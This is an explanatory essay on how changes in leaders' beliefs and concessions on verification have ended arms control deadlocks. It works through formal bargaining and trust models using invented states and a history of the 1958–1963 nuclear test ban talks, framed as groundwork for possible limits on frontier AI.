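# How changed leader beliefs and verification concessions have broken arms control deadlocks, and whether they could do so for frontier AI

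## What blocks arms control talks

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, test, deploy or use. Some agreements ban a whole class of weapon, others cap numbers, and a few only require each side to tell the other what it has. Arms control agreements are uncommon. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put world military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2% of world output, and observed that states arm largely without agreed limits, now as in the past. They find this puzzling because two rivals who could foresee the outcome of an arms race could agree to it in advance and save the money they would have spent on the race.

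Arms control talks often stall for years. Some deadlocks have ended after a leader changed their view of the rival or the weapon, after one side made concessions on how each would verify the other's compliance, or after both. Whether similar changes could lead to limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) depends on what blocked the earlier talks.

### Two obstacles

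Two invented states, Arvia and Belmar, each have 150 long-range missiles and are building more. Arvia keeps its missiles in silos (concrete shafts in the ground), while Belmar carries its own on trucks. The race costs each state $10 billion a year, and neither is getting ahead. A limit of 100 missiles each would cut that yearly cost to $6 billion and leave the balance about where it is. Both states would gain from the limit, but they may still fail to agree on it.

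One obstacle is the fear of cheating. If Arvia scraps 50 missiles but Belmar hides 50 instead, Belmar ends up with 150 to Arvia's 100, and Arvia may find out too late to catch up. Negotiators call a secret or sudden move past an agreed limit "breakout". Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why deals fail, because a state can prove what weapons it has by opening its territory to inspectors, whereas it cannot prove its resolve this way. But access good enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets useful in a conflict, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off. For example, Belmar's missile trucks would survive a war only if Arvia did not know where to find them, and an inspector who counts the trucks also learns where they are.

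The other obstacle is the fear of unilateral advantage, a gain in relative power that one side gets from an agreement, from cheating on it or from refusing it. Arvia and Belmar could strike many different deals, each dividing the gains differently. A limit on silo missiles alone would weaken Arvia, and a limit on truck missiles alone would weaken Belmar. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes a tension between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best possible terms. Those terms may cover issues other than weapons. For example, Belmar might refuse to sign until Arvia drops its claim to a disputed strait. Making agreement on one issue conditional on agreement on another is called linkage.

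Some governments want an advantage over their rivals and say so, at least in private. *The Purposes of Arms Control* lists three reasons why states negotiate: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that most reward striking first) and advantage. Its main example is the 1972 treaty on ballistic missile defences, whose American supporters pursued all three at once. Governments can therefore seek an advantage and still reach a deal. This is a problem for Trachtenberg (2025), who argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States wants to keep stable.

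Coe and Vaynman doubt that a desire for superiority can block a deal on its own, because even a state that wants to be ahead should prefer to get ahead cheaply. If Arvia would win the race by 200 missiles to 150, it and its rival could agree to those numbers today and save the expense of racing. This argument works only if both leaders expect the same result from the race. If each thinks her own side would come out ahead, no pair of numbers will satisfy both.

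The two obstacles call for different remedies. Arvia gains nothing from more inspectors if the limit falls only on silos, or from a fairer ratio if nobody can count the trucks. Outsiders can easily confuse the two, because a government that dislikes the terms can always complain that the other side's compliance would be impossible to check.

### The means of verification

Verification means judging whether a party is keeping an agreement, using both monitoring data and political judgement. Monitoring is the narrower task of collecting information, by any means, about what a party is doing. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) calls the final judgement "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", since the data always leave some doubt. Because no treaty is fully verifiable, American officials have usually asked whether they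 could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond to it. For example, three hidden missiles would make no difference to Arvia, but fifty might.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors, which need no permission from the state observed. They work best on things that are large and slow to build. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, note that digging one American missile silo, about 24 metres deep, produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and they judge large-scale silo construction nearly impossible to conceal. Belmar could therefore monitor Arvia's silos by satellite. Arvia would have more trouble tracking Belmar's trucks, which move and can park under a roof. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds that satellites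 are poorly suited to finding underground facilities or small activities inside large building complexes. Remote sensing exposes little that the observed state could have hidden. The observer also gives up some secrecy if it publishes a photograph, because the image reveals how good its camera is.

A state can make its weapons easier for satellites to monitor. Arvia might open its silo doors at an agreed hour, or Belmar might park its trucks in the open. Morić and Korda propose a whole regime of such "cooperative technical means", largely because Russia now opposes intrusive inspections. A satellite could count the warheads on an uncovered missile but could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would only give a maximum. They accept that such a regime would at first be less likely to catch cheating than one with inspectors. But they point out that in January 2025, almost two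 years after Russia suspended its part in the New START treaty on nuclear arsenals, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. American analysts had years of inspection data to build on, however, so this is weaker evidence that monitoring without inspectors would work for a weapon that no foreigner has ever inspected.

Declarations are lists in which a state reports how many missiles it has, of what type, and at which bases. A list proves nothing by itself, but it gives the other side a claim to test, and any missile found that is not on the list is a violation. However, the other side could also use the list of bases to choose targets. Aircraft can carry cameras and other sensors closer than satellites can, but they need permission from the state they fly over and may collect much information unrelated to the treaty.

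In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place on the host state's territory. A routine inspection follows a schedule, so the host can prepare for it. A short-notice inspection gives the host less time to hide things, without accusing it of cheating. Under some treaties, people or instruments also stay permanently at a factory gate to check what comes out. Inspectors can look inside buildings and missile canisters. If every permitted missile carries a tag that the host cannot copy, inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single untagged missile, without counting the whole force.

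Inspections can deter cheating without covering every site. Suppose Belmar declares 50 truck depots and hides its extra missiles at one of them. If Arvia inspects ten depots a year, picked at random, it has a 20% chance of visiting the one with the missiles in the first year and a 67% chance of visiting it at least once in five years (1 − 0.8⁵). But an inspection is a snapshot of one place at one time, as The Foreign Service Journal (2009) put it, and the host has to agree to every element of it. If the extra missiles are in a forest that Belmar never declared, Arvia has no chance of finding them by inspecting depots.

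Challenge inspections, which one side demands at short notice at a place it chooses, are meant for sites like the forest. UNIDIR calls them the most contentious type of on-site inspection because the demand implies that a violation may have occurred. It notes that inspectors rarely get access "anytime, anywhere" because they need approval and time to travel, and the host can find reasons for delay. Challenge inspections also expose the most secrets unrelated to compliance. Arvia could name a site because it suspects missiles there, or because it wants to see a nearby radar. The usual safeguard is managed access, a set of rules that lets the host shield such secrets. The host may cover equipment with a cloth, switch off computers or admit inspectors only to randomly selected rooms. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister, but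 only at a resolution too coarse to reveal the missile's design.

A side makes a verification concession when it accepts verification terms it had refused, either by allowing more inspection or by demanding less. Belmar may admit inspectors to its depots, or Arvia may stop asking for them and settle for satellite monitoring. Both concessions move the talks forward, but the second leaves Arvia with more of the risk.

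### What a leader believes

There is no technical answer to how much checking is enough. According to UNIDIR, it depends on the trust between the parties, the likelihood of cheating and the damage cheating would do, all of which must be estimated. The Congressional Research Service observes that analysts' cheating scenarios may reflect the political climate of the time. Evidence often cannot settle the question either. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, separates risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not, and places arms control negotiators much closer to uncertainty. She argues that they then fall back on mental shortcuts such as planning for the worst case. This gives a leader's own convictions considerable influence, and four of them matter most here.

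Talks can stall because Arvia doesn't know whether Belmar wants missiles in order to attack or because it is afraid of Arvia. Nelson reports an old dispute among theorists over whether this should matter. Kenneth Waltz held that intentions are unknowable and may change, so a prudent state watches capabilities. John Mearsheimer replied, in effect, that capabilities are threatening because intentions are uncertain. Coe and Vaynman hold that states don't need trust if monitoring is good enough. That is true in principle, but where the trade-off keeps monitoring well below that standard, states have to rely on their beliefs about each other's intentions.

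A leader may refuse to limit a weapon because she thinks it is too valuable. Arvia's president, for example, may think that 50 more missiles would win a war or decide a crisis. If she comes to think that Belmar would match them, she gives up much less by accepting a limit.

Weisiger thinks the main thing missing among today's great powers is leaders who see the danger of having no arms control agreement as serious enough to worry about. He suspects that each further year without nuclear use makes this concern harder to generate.

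**The risk of being inspected.** Belmar's president may expect foreign inspectors to be spies, or expect them to learn nothing important. Experience can correct this kind of belief more easily than the others. Before inspections began under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies feared that they would expose commercial secrets. Ten years later, UNIDIR judged that these fears had not come true.

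### Belief, position and interest

Suppose that Belmar, after six years of refusal, offers to admit inspectors to its truck depots. Its president's beliefs may have changed; for example, he may now think that Arvia does not plan to attack, or that inspectors would learn little.

He may also believe what he believed before. Perhaps he was willing to accept inspectors all along but held the offer back until Arvia offered something in return. In that case, only his negotiating position, what his government asks for or offers, has changed. Weisiger explains that leaders' negotiating positions often differ from their beliefs because a leader who looks too eager for an agreement invites the other side to demand more. Even a leader who badly wants a deal therefore has reason to appear indifferent.

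What Belmar stands to gain or lose may also have changed. Its economy may have shrunk so much that it can no longer afford the arms race, or it may have moved its best missiles to submarines and have nothing left at the depots worth hiding. In either case, the president is responding to a new situation rather than reinterpreting the old one. Finally, Belmar may have a new president who always favoured inspections, so its policy changed without anyone changing their mind. Sometimes a leader is persuaded but the generals are not, and the offer stays the same.

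These causes are hard to tell apart afterwards because they all lead to the same offer on the same date. They also tend to occur together, as when a new leader takes office during an economic crisis. Participants' accounts are unreliable, because they have reason to hide their eagerness before a deal and to credit themselves with foresight once it has succeeded. Records can be thin, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes how little the Soviet side left for historians to work with. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, found that inferences from past events often influence policy far more than the evidence for them warrants, but a leader can also cite a lesson of history to justify a decision made for other reasons. Tetlock, a psychologist writing on American and Soviet foreign policy, counted five uses of the word "learning" among scholars, some of them incompatible.

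The strongest evidence that a leader's belief changed would be private papers from before the offer that show the leader moving from one view to another while the country's circumstances stayed much the same. During the talks, Arvia has to judge without such papers whether a leader's belief has changed. It can look instead for a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating.

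Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a change in a leader's beliefs or a verification concession ends a deadlock. Formal models can show when a bargain is possible, but not whether any real leader reasoned that way. Documents from two long negotiations, over nuclear tests (1958 to 1963) and intermediate-range missiles (1981 to 1987), can show whether a leader's view changed before or after the offer did, though two cases are too few to show how common that sequence is. Studies and experiments on leaders help explain why people revise their beliefs, but they don't establish whether a revised belief would have produced a treaty. Comparing agreements tests whether the pattern holds beyond the famous cases, although the cases compared differ in many ways at once. The record of US–China talks on AI shows positions but rarely beliefs. Technical designs for verified limits on AI can establish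 what an inspector might be able to measure, but not whether any leader would allow the inspection.

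## Formal models of when a bargain exists

Game theorists study bargaining by giving each side a fixed set of choices, attaching a payoff to every outcome and working out each side's best choices. This can show when no agreement would satisfy both sides and what change would make one possible. Coe and Vaynman built such a model to explain why the trade-off between transparency and security so often prevents arms control.

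### The closed deal

In the basic version, only one state (here Belmar) can arm, and the other (Arvia) monitors it. In every period, they bargain over how to divide something they both want, such as control of the disputed strait. Arvia moves first, either offering a division or taking a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Coe and Vaynman treat these actions alike because each is an expensive way to preserve Arvia's power relative to Belmar's.

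If Arvia makes an offer, Belmar decides whether to open its territory to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict. If Belmar accepts, it can still pay to arm in secret. If the effort succeeds, Arvia finds out at once, because Belmar wants to use its new weapons as leverage in bargaining. If it fails, Belmar can try again in the next period, but Arvia may have noticed the attempt.

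With no deal, Belmar arms and keeps inspectors out, and Arvia either puts up with this or fights. Belmar keeps inspectors out because whatever they learned would help Arvia in a conflict. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix of proofs, Belmar is not hiding the arming, which Arvia expects anyway.

A deal has to beat this outcome for both sides. Belmar promises not to arm, Arvia gives it a larger share of the strait in return, and Arvia withdraws the larger share if it catches Belmar cheating. In a "closed deal" Belmar admits nobody, so Arvia relies on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. Such a deal exists if and only if

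δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a payoff in the next period counts compared with one now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period's effort to arm succeeds | 0.2 |
| k | Cost to Belmar of one period's effort | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that Arvia detects an effort that has not succeeded | 0.1 |
| S | Surplus: everything there is to divide, less what the two sides would get without the deal | 1 |
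| W | What Belmar could expect from a conflict once newly armed | W − V = 3 |
| V | What Belmar gets if Arvia catches it and the deal ends | |

The right-hand side is Belmar's temptation to cheat. It equals the gain from new weapons, multiplied by the chance of getting them and discounted because they arrive a period later, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward that Belmar puts at risk. Arvia can offer at most S, because it would do better without the deal if it offered more. Belmar loses the reward if the effort succeeds, since Arvia then knows, or if it fails and Arvia detects it. The bracket adds the probabilities of these two outcomes.

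The values in the table are illustrative. With δ at 0.9, everything the two states could ever divide is worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10, so the deal would save a tenth of it. When Arvia has a 10% chance of detecting a failed effort, the left side is 0.9 × 0.28 × 1 = 0.252 and the right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 = 0.44. The left side is smaller, so Belmar would cheat and there is no deal. If Belmar kept trying, it would have about a 71% chance (0.2/0.28) of getting its weapons before Arvia caught it.

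If Arvia launches better satellites and τ rises to 0.5, the left side becomes 0.54 and the deal holds. Monitoring is still far from perfect, because one time in three a state that kept cheating would succeed before it was detected. The break-even value of τ is about 0.36. Coe and Vaynman call the need to reach this minimum the transparency requirement.

The deal also becomes possible if τ stays at 0.1 but the gain from arming, W − V, falls from 3 to 1.8. The right side is then 0.224, slightly below the 0.252 on the left. The gain might fall, for example, because Belmar's president now thinks Arvia would soon match any missiles he added. He then gives up the weapons even though Arvia can see no more than before.

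Both results hold the other values fixed, but S may change. A surplus of 1 assumes that without a deal the two states would end up in a conflict or an arms race. If Arvia would merely tolerate Belmar's arming, a deal would save only what Belmar spends on arms, about 0.36 here. Neither remedy would then be enough, since better monitoring gives 0.19 where 0.44 is needed, and the smaller gain gives 0.09 where 0.224 is needed. This fits Weisiger's suspicion that agreements are hard to reach when leaders do not fear going without one.

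Coe and Vaynman also solve a version in which both states can arm, which is closer to most real rivalries. A single surplus must then be enough to deter both states from cheating. If Arvia faces the same costs and temptations as Belmar, a 50% chance of detection on each side is no longer enough for a closed deal. With the other values unchanged, that chance would have to rise to about 97%.

The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the size of the limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads would shift the balance less.

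### When inspection undoes the bargain

If Arvia cannot see enough from outside, Belmar can let inspectors in. The same inequality applies to this "open deal", but with a higher τ. Suppose first that inspectors learn only whether Belmar is complying. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of monitoring short of perfect would then always support a deal, however tempting the weapon. With perfect monitoring, Belmar would face the same response if it cheated as if it had never signed, so Arvia would risk nothing by trying the deal. The proof assumes that each period is short enough that Belmar can do little arming within it.

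Real inspectors learn other things as well, and this adds a second condition. Each side has a way to leave the deal. Arvia can use what the inspectors saw to attack or out-build Belmar while Belmar is still open. Belmar can expel the inspectors and start arming. The deal survives only if the values of these two exits add up to no more than the total available:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

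X is the value to Arvia of a conflict after inspectors have been inside Belmar, and V is Belmar's payoff if its rearmament fails and the deal is over. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two have already divided.

Suppose a conflict is worth 7 to Arvia and 2 to Belmar, or 5 to Belmar once it is newly armed. The surplus is still 1 and the gain is still 3. If the inspectors learn nothing useful, X stays at 7 and the left side is 9.54, which is within the 10 available. If they learn where Belmar hides its missile trucks, X might rise to 8. The left side would then be 10.44, and no division of the strait would keep both states in the deal. The deal can hold only if X is no higher than about 7.5.

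Coe and Vaynman call this ceiling the security requirement. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both this requirement and the transparency requirement. Arvia might promise not to exploit what it learns, but Belmar has no reason to believe the promise. So Belmar refuses the inspections, and Arvia cannot tell whether Belmar is arming.

How much inspection a state can allow before it becomes dangerous depends on what else inspectors would find at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on building it into weapons. Verifying the first requires inspecting a few large plants, which work slowly. Verifying the second could require inspecting many military bases, where a small team might build the weapons quickly and disguise the work as ordinary explosives testing.

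If some level of inspection meets both requirements, either side can bring the talks to that level by making a concession on verification. A third party could also do the inspecting and report only whether Belmar has complied, which would in principle remove the trade-off. But Belmar would have to believe that Arvia's spies had not penetrated the inspectorate, and Arvia would have to believe that the inspectors would report a violation.

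### Mistaken beliefs and trust

Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know every value in the model and know that the other side knows them too. The only thing hidden from Arvia is whether Belmar is arming. In the model, then, W − V can fall only if the weapon becomes less useful, not because a president changes his mind. Yet the historical cases they use as evidence depend on how officials perceived the trade-off, so their explanation relies on beliefs that could be wrong, which the model does not allow.

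Such beliefs are central to the political scientist Andrew Kydd's work on trust and reassurance. He studied the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes its rival less safe. In his model, as Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe it in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, a state is trustworthy if it would rather match its rival's restraint than exploit it, and untrustworthy if it would rather exploit it. Each state knows its own type but not its rival's, and its trust is the probability it assigns to the rival being trustworthy.

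Suppose Arvia would gladly stop building missiles if Belmar did. Its payoff is 0 if both hold back, −1 if only Arvia races, −2 if both race, and −8 if only Belmar races. Arvia thinks Belmar is trustworthy with probability p. A trustworthy Belmar would hold back, and an untrustworthy one would race. Arvia's expected payoff is then −8(1 − p) from restraint and −p − 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good when p ≥ 6(1 − p), which means p must be at least 6/7, or about 86%. A president of Arvia who put p at 80% would still race, even though she thought Belmar was probably trustworthy.

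If inspectors would catch a cheating Belmar early enough to cut Arvia's loss from 8 to 3, the comparison becomes −3(1 − p) against −p − 2(1 − p), and a probability of 1/2 is enough. A president who puts the probability at 60% would therefore refuse restraint without the inspections and accept it with them. One who puts it at 90% would accept it either way. Changed beliefs and verification are partial substitutes, because inspections lower the probability a leader needs before she accepts restraint.

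Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, use payoffs of the same form, for which the trust needed is w/(w + b). Here w is how much worse it is to be exploited than to race, and b is how much better it is to match a rival's restraint than to exploit it. The formula shows that a president's other beliefs matter as well:

| What changes for Arvia | Being exploited | Both race | Exploiting | Trust needed |
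|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −8 | −2 | −1 | 6/7 (86%) |
| Inspections give early warning | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1/2 (50%) |
| The president comes to think racing twice as costly | −8 | −4 | −1 | 4/5 (80%) |
| The president comes to think a lead has no value | −8 | −2 | −2 | 3/4 (75%) |

Jervis (1978) reached a similar conclusion in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating no matter what the other does. He found that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does less harm, when mutual hostility does more harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

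Verification can substitute for trust only up to a point. If Arvia's president thinks there is a 40% chance that Belmar is trustworthy, verification would have to cut her loss from 8 to about 2.7. Inspections intrusive enough to do that may violate the security requirement, in which case she will hold back only if something else raises her trust.

The calculation also assumes that a trustworthy Belmar would hold back, but it would do so only if it trusted Arvia, and it may doubt whether Arvia trusts it. Acharya and Ramsay show that such doubts can prevent cooperation. In their model, both states want to cooperate if military technology favours the defender but not if it favours the attacker, and their estimates of which it favours may be slightly wrong. A state whose estimate clearly favours the attacker races. A state whose estimate is slightly more favourable to the defender sees an even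 chance that its rival's estimate is less favourable than its own, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to each higher estimate, so the states race whatever their estimates are. They do so even if each is certain that the defender has the advantage and certain that the other is certain of it too.

In its simplest version, this argument requires w to be larger than b. Without inspections, Arvia's w is 6 and its b is 1, so the argument applies. Inspections lower w to 1, equal to b, so the argument no longer applies. Good verification can therefore both lower the trust each side needs and stop small doubts from spreading.

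Diplomatic assurances have much less effect in this model. Acharya and Ramsay prove that if only one side can speak, and it chooses from a finite set of messages, its messages have no effect. Yoder and Haynes reply that states in the model can only talk, so the result does not rule out reassurance through costly action.

### Costly signals and why rivals discount them

In Kydd's model, two states play the same game twice, and the stakes can differ between rounds. If the first-round stakes are very low, even an untrustworthy state will hold back, hoping to exploit its rival later. If they are very high, even a trustworthy state will not risk holding back. At stakes in between, only trustworthy states hold back, so restraint is a costly signal that proves a state is trustworthy.

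Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory, and their payoffs show which first-round stakes can separate trustworthy players from untrustworthy ones. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents if neither cooperated and nothing for being exploited. An untrustworthy player earned $1 for exploiting and 67 cents for mutual cooperation. Suppose one player in three is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player who fakes cooperation in the first round gives up 33 cents times the ratio of first-round to second-round stakes. In return, he has a one-in-three chance of earning an extra 67 cents by exploiting a trustworthy player in the second round, an average gain of about 22 cents. Faking therefore loses money on average once the first-round stakes exceed two-thirds of the second-round stakes, while a trustworthy player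 will cooperate until the first-round stakes are twice the second-round stakes.

Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find such a range, however little they trust each other at first, but it can be very narrow. With the same payoffs, if only one player in ten is trustworthy, the first-round stakes must be between 20% and 25% of the second-round stakes. Real leaders could hardly judge the importance of a concession that precisely.

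The experiment had 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, and the signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When first-round stakes were a fifth of second-round stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the stakes were doubled instead, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when first-round stakes were intermediate, but even then they failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time if initial trust was low. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so this shortfall is hard to dismiss. Heads of government may behave differently from students playing for about a dollar, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more trusting.

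The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed reassurance by small steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under his plan, one state announces a modest unilateral concession and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It invites the rival to reciprocate and takes a larger step if the rival does. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to deter an attack even if the rival never reciprocates.

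How many steps this takes depends on how much each one reveals about trustworthiness. Suppose Arvia's president thinks there is a 30% chance that Belmar is trustworthy. Belmar then closes a missile base, which she thinks a trustworthy Belmar would do with 80% probability and an untrustworthy one with 20%. Her trust should rise to 63% (0.24/0.38), which is enough for restraint with the inspections in the earlier example, but not without them. A second step that was equally informative, and independent of the first, would raise it to 87%, just above the 6/7 (about 86%) she needs without inspections.

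Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives reason to expect leaders to learn less than this, because people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. A president who is sure of Belmar's hostility may take the closed base for a trick, or for proof that her own pressure is working. She then thinks an untrustworthy Belmar would have been as likely to close the base as a trustworthy one, so her trust stays at 30% however many such steps Belmar takes. She may be right. If the base was obsolete, Belmar gave up nothing by closing it.

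### Which technologies are hard to verify

So far, the chance of detection and the harm done by inspection have been numbers picked for an example. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) relate both to the technology that states want to limit. Nearly all military technology has civilian uses, and they argue that two properties determine how much this complicates arms control.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It is high for warships, which differ from merchant ships in size, shape and materials, and low for many drones. It also depends on whether the two uses follow different paths of development and deployment, and on how fast a state can convert one to the other. When distinguishability is low, Arvia needs more access to have the same chance of detection.

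Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement does not cover. A visit to a drone factory may reveal information about many other weapons and products, whereas a visit to a uranium plant reveals little about a state's tanks or aircraft.

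Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 weapons technologies as 29 episodes, because some changed over time. Nuclear technology has low distinguishability, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but it is poorly integrated, and many states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Warships are highly integrated but easy to distinguish, and states limited them between the world wars, using their own intelligence to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space systems since 1970 fall into it. Of these, states reached an agreement only on biotechnology, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

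A deadlock may end when these properties change. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted on-site inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger and looked different, and the United States had stopped asking for inspections. This was a verification concession, but Vaynman and Volpe attribute it largely to the changes in the rockets. If they are right, neither government had to view the other more favorably.

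Their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors or technologies that only support or improve other weapons. They expected most of the excluded technologies to count as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no agreement limits them. But they also thought states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence that verification was the obstacle. Their results therefore do not show directly whether states could agree to limit AI chips.

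### What the models leave out

In these models, each state acts as a single person, so no general or legislature can block a deal the leader wants. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic fights over verification mostly result from the trade-off, since hawks on each side demand inspections that the other side cannot safely accept. That may be true of hawks who sincerely want verification, but not of those who use it as a pretext for opposing a deal.

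Coe and Vaynman also ask only whether an acceptable deal exists. In their model, Arvia makes one offer per period, and the result does not depend on how the two states split the surplus. This almost entirely removes the fear of unilateral advantage from the model.

Monitoring in the model can miss cheating but never gives a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their conclusions, though a high rate would make deals harder to sustain because a state might be punished while complying. Their model also leaves out the harm done by limiting civilian activity. For example, banning all motor vehicles would make it easy to check that nobody was building armoured ones, but no economy could withstand the ban.

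The largest gap is the lack of an explanation for where beliefs come from. Kydd's players start with a given level of trust and revise it correctly when they see a signal. The model doesn't explain why one president rethinks her view of a rival while another, shown the same evidence, does not. Nor can anyone measure p or W − V for an actual leader, so after a treaty a theorist can nearly always find values that would have produced it.

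## The documentary record of the test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

From 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear weapons tests. They agreed instead on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. Historians have far more American papers than Soviet ones, so they can follow President John F. Kennedy's reasoning more closely than Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's.

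The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, traces the talks to public fear of radioactive fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the United States to stop too. President Dwight Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists should first study whether anyone could police a ban.

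### Earthquakes and explosions

A test in the open air can be detected by its radioactive debris, sound waves and electromagnetic signals. An underground test mainly shakes the ground, as an earthquake does. Seismologists could usually record and locate a tremor, but they often could not identify its cause. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, the American and British governments stated jointly in April 1962 that there were "a great many cases" in which instruments could not tell natural disturbances from artificial ones.

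The scientists met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a tremor needed an on-site inspection. The three governments suspended testing and opened negotiations on 31 October.

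Within weeks, American officials had new data suggesting that many more Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors would have to visit the sites of about 1,715 Soviet tremors a year to have more than a negligible chance of identifying even one of a series of small tests. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests". The data were wrong because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists challenged the figures at the time, but secrecy kept American scientists from finding the error for several years. By 1962 Project VELA, a Pentagon research programme on detecting tests, had found far fewer tremors that anyone could mistake for explosions.

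Some tremors would remain ambiguous, and Washington wanted on-site inspections for these, though nobody expected to inspect them all. Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, reported in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence".

### Inspectors as spies

The Soviet negotiators at first demanded a veto over each inspection. Khrushchev made a concession in May 1959 by suggesting a fixed annual number of inspections, which would remove the need to vote on each one. In 1961 his government added a demand for a three-member control council that could act only unanimously. The State Department called the Soviet terms "tantamount to self-inspection".

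Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that Western scientists who called for inspections were part of a plan to bring spies into the Soviet Union. State Department records show that Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador in Moscow, had reported in July 1962 that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", though Thompson doubted that this was Khrushchev's main reason for refusing inspections. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the transparency–security trade-off for a state that wanted to hide its weakness.

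Khrushchev's suspicion of inspections had some basis. Eisenhower had said privately in January 1959 that putting "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union was valuable in itself. In late 1962, Soviet security officers caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had passed secrets to the West. Kennedy did not seem to grasp how much this suspicion mattered. His December 1962 *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* offered an early form of managed access, under which Soviet officials could take any reasonable precaution while escorting inspectors to a site. But he added that he was not sure he understood why inspections gave Khrushchev so much difficulty.

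### Seven against three

Most of the bargaining was over how many inspections each side would accept on its territory in a year.

| Date | American and British demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No number stated | None |

Washington initially wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, as Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained in a letter that the State Department holds as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Soviet scientists estimated at most 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections, while American estimates went up to 100, which gave 20. VELA then allowed Washington to ask for fewer inspections. By January 1963 Kennedy had authorised his disarmament chief, William Foster, to settle for five.

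A simple calculation shows how the number of inspections affects the chance of visiting a secret test site. If there are 60 unidentified tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random, three inspections have a 1 − (55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58), or about 23%, chance of including at least one test site. With seven inspections the chance is about 47%, and with twelve about 69%. Real inspectors would choose better because they would have intelligence reports, but they might visit the right site and find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in 1959 that an on-site inspection had a "very small" chance of success.

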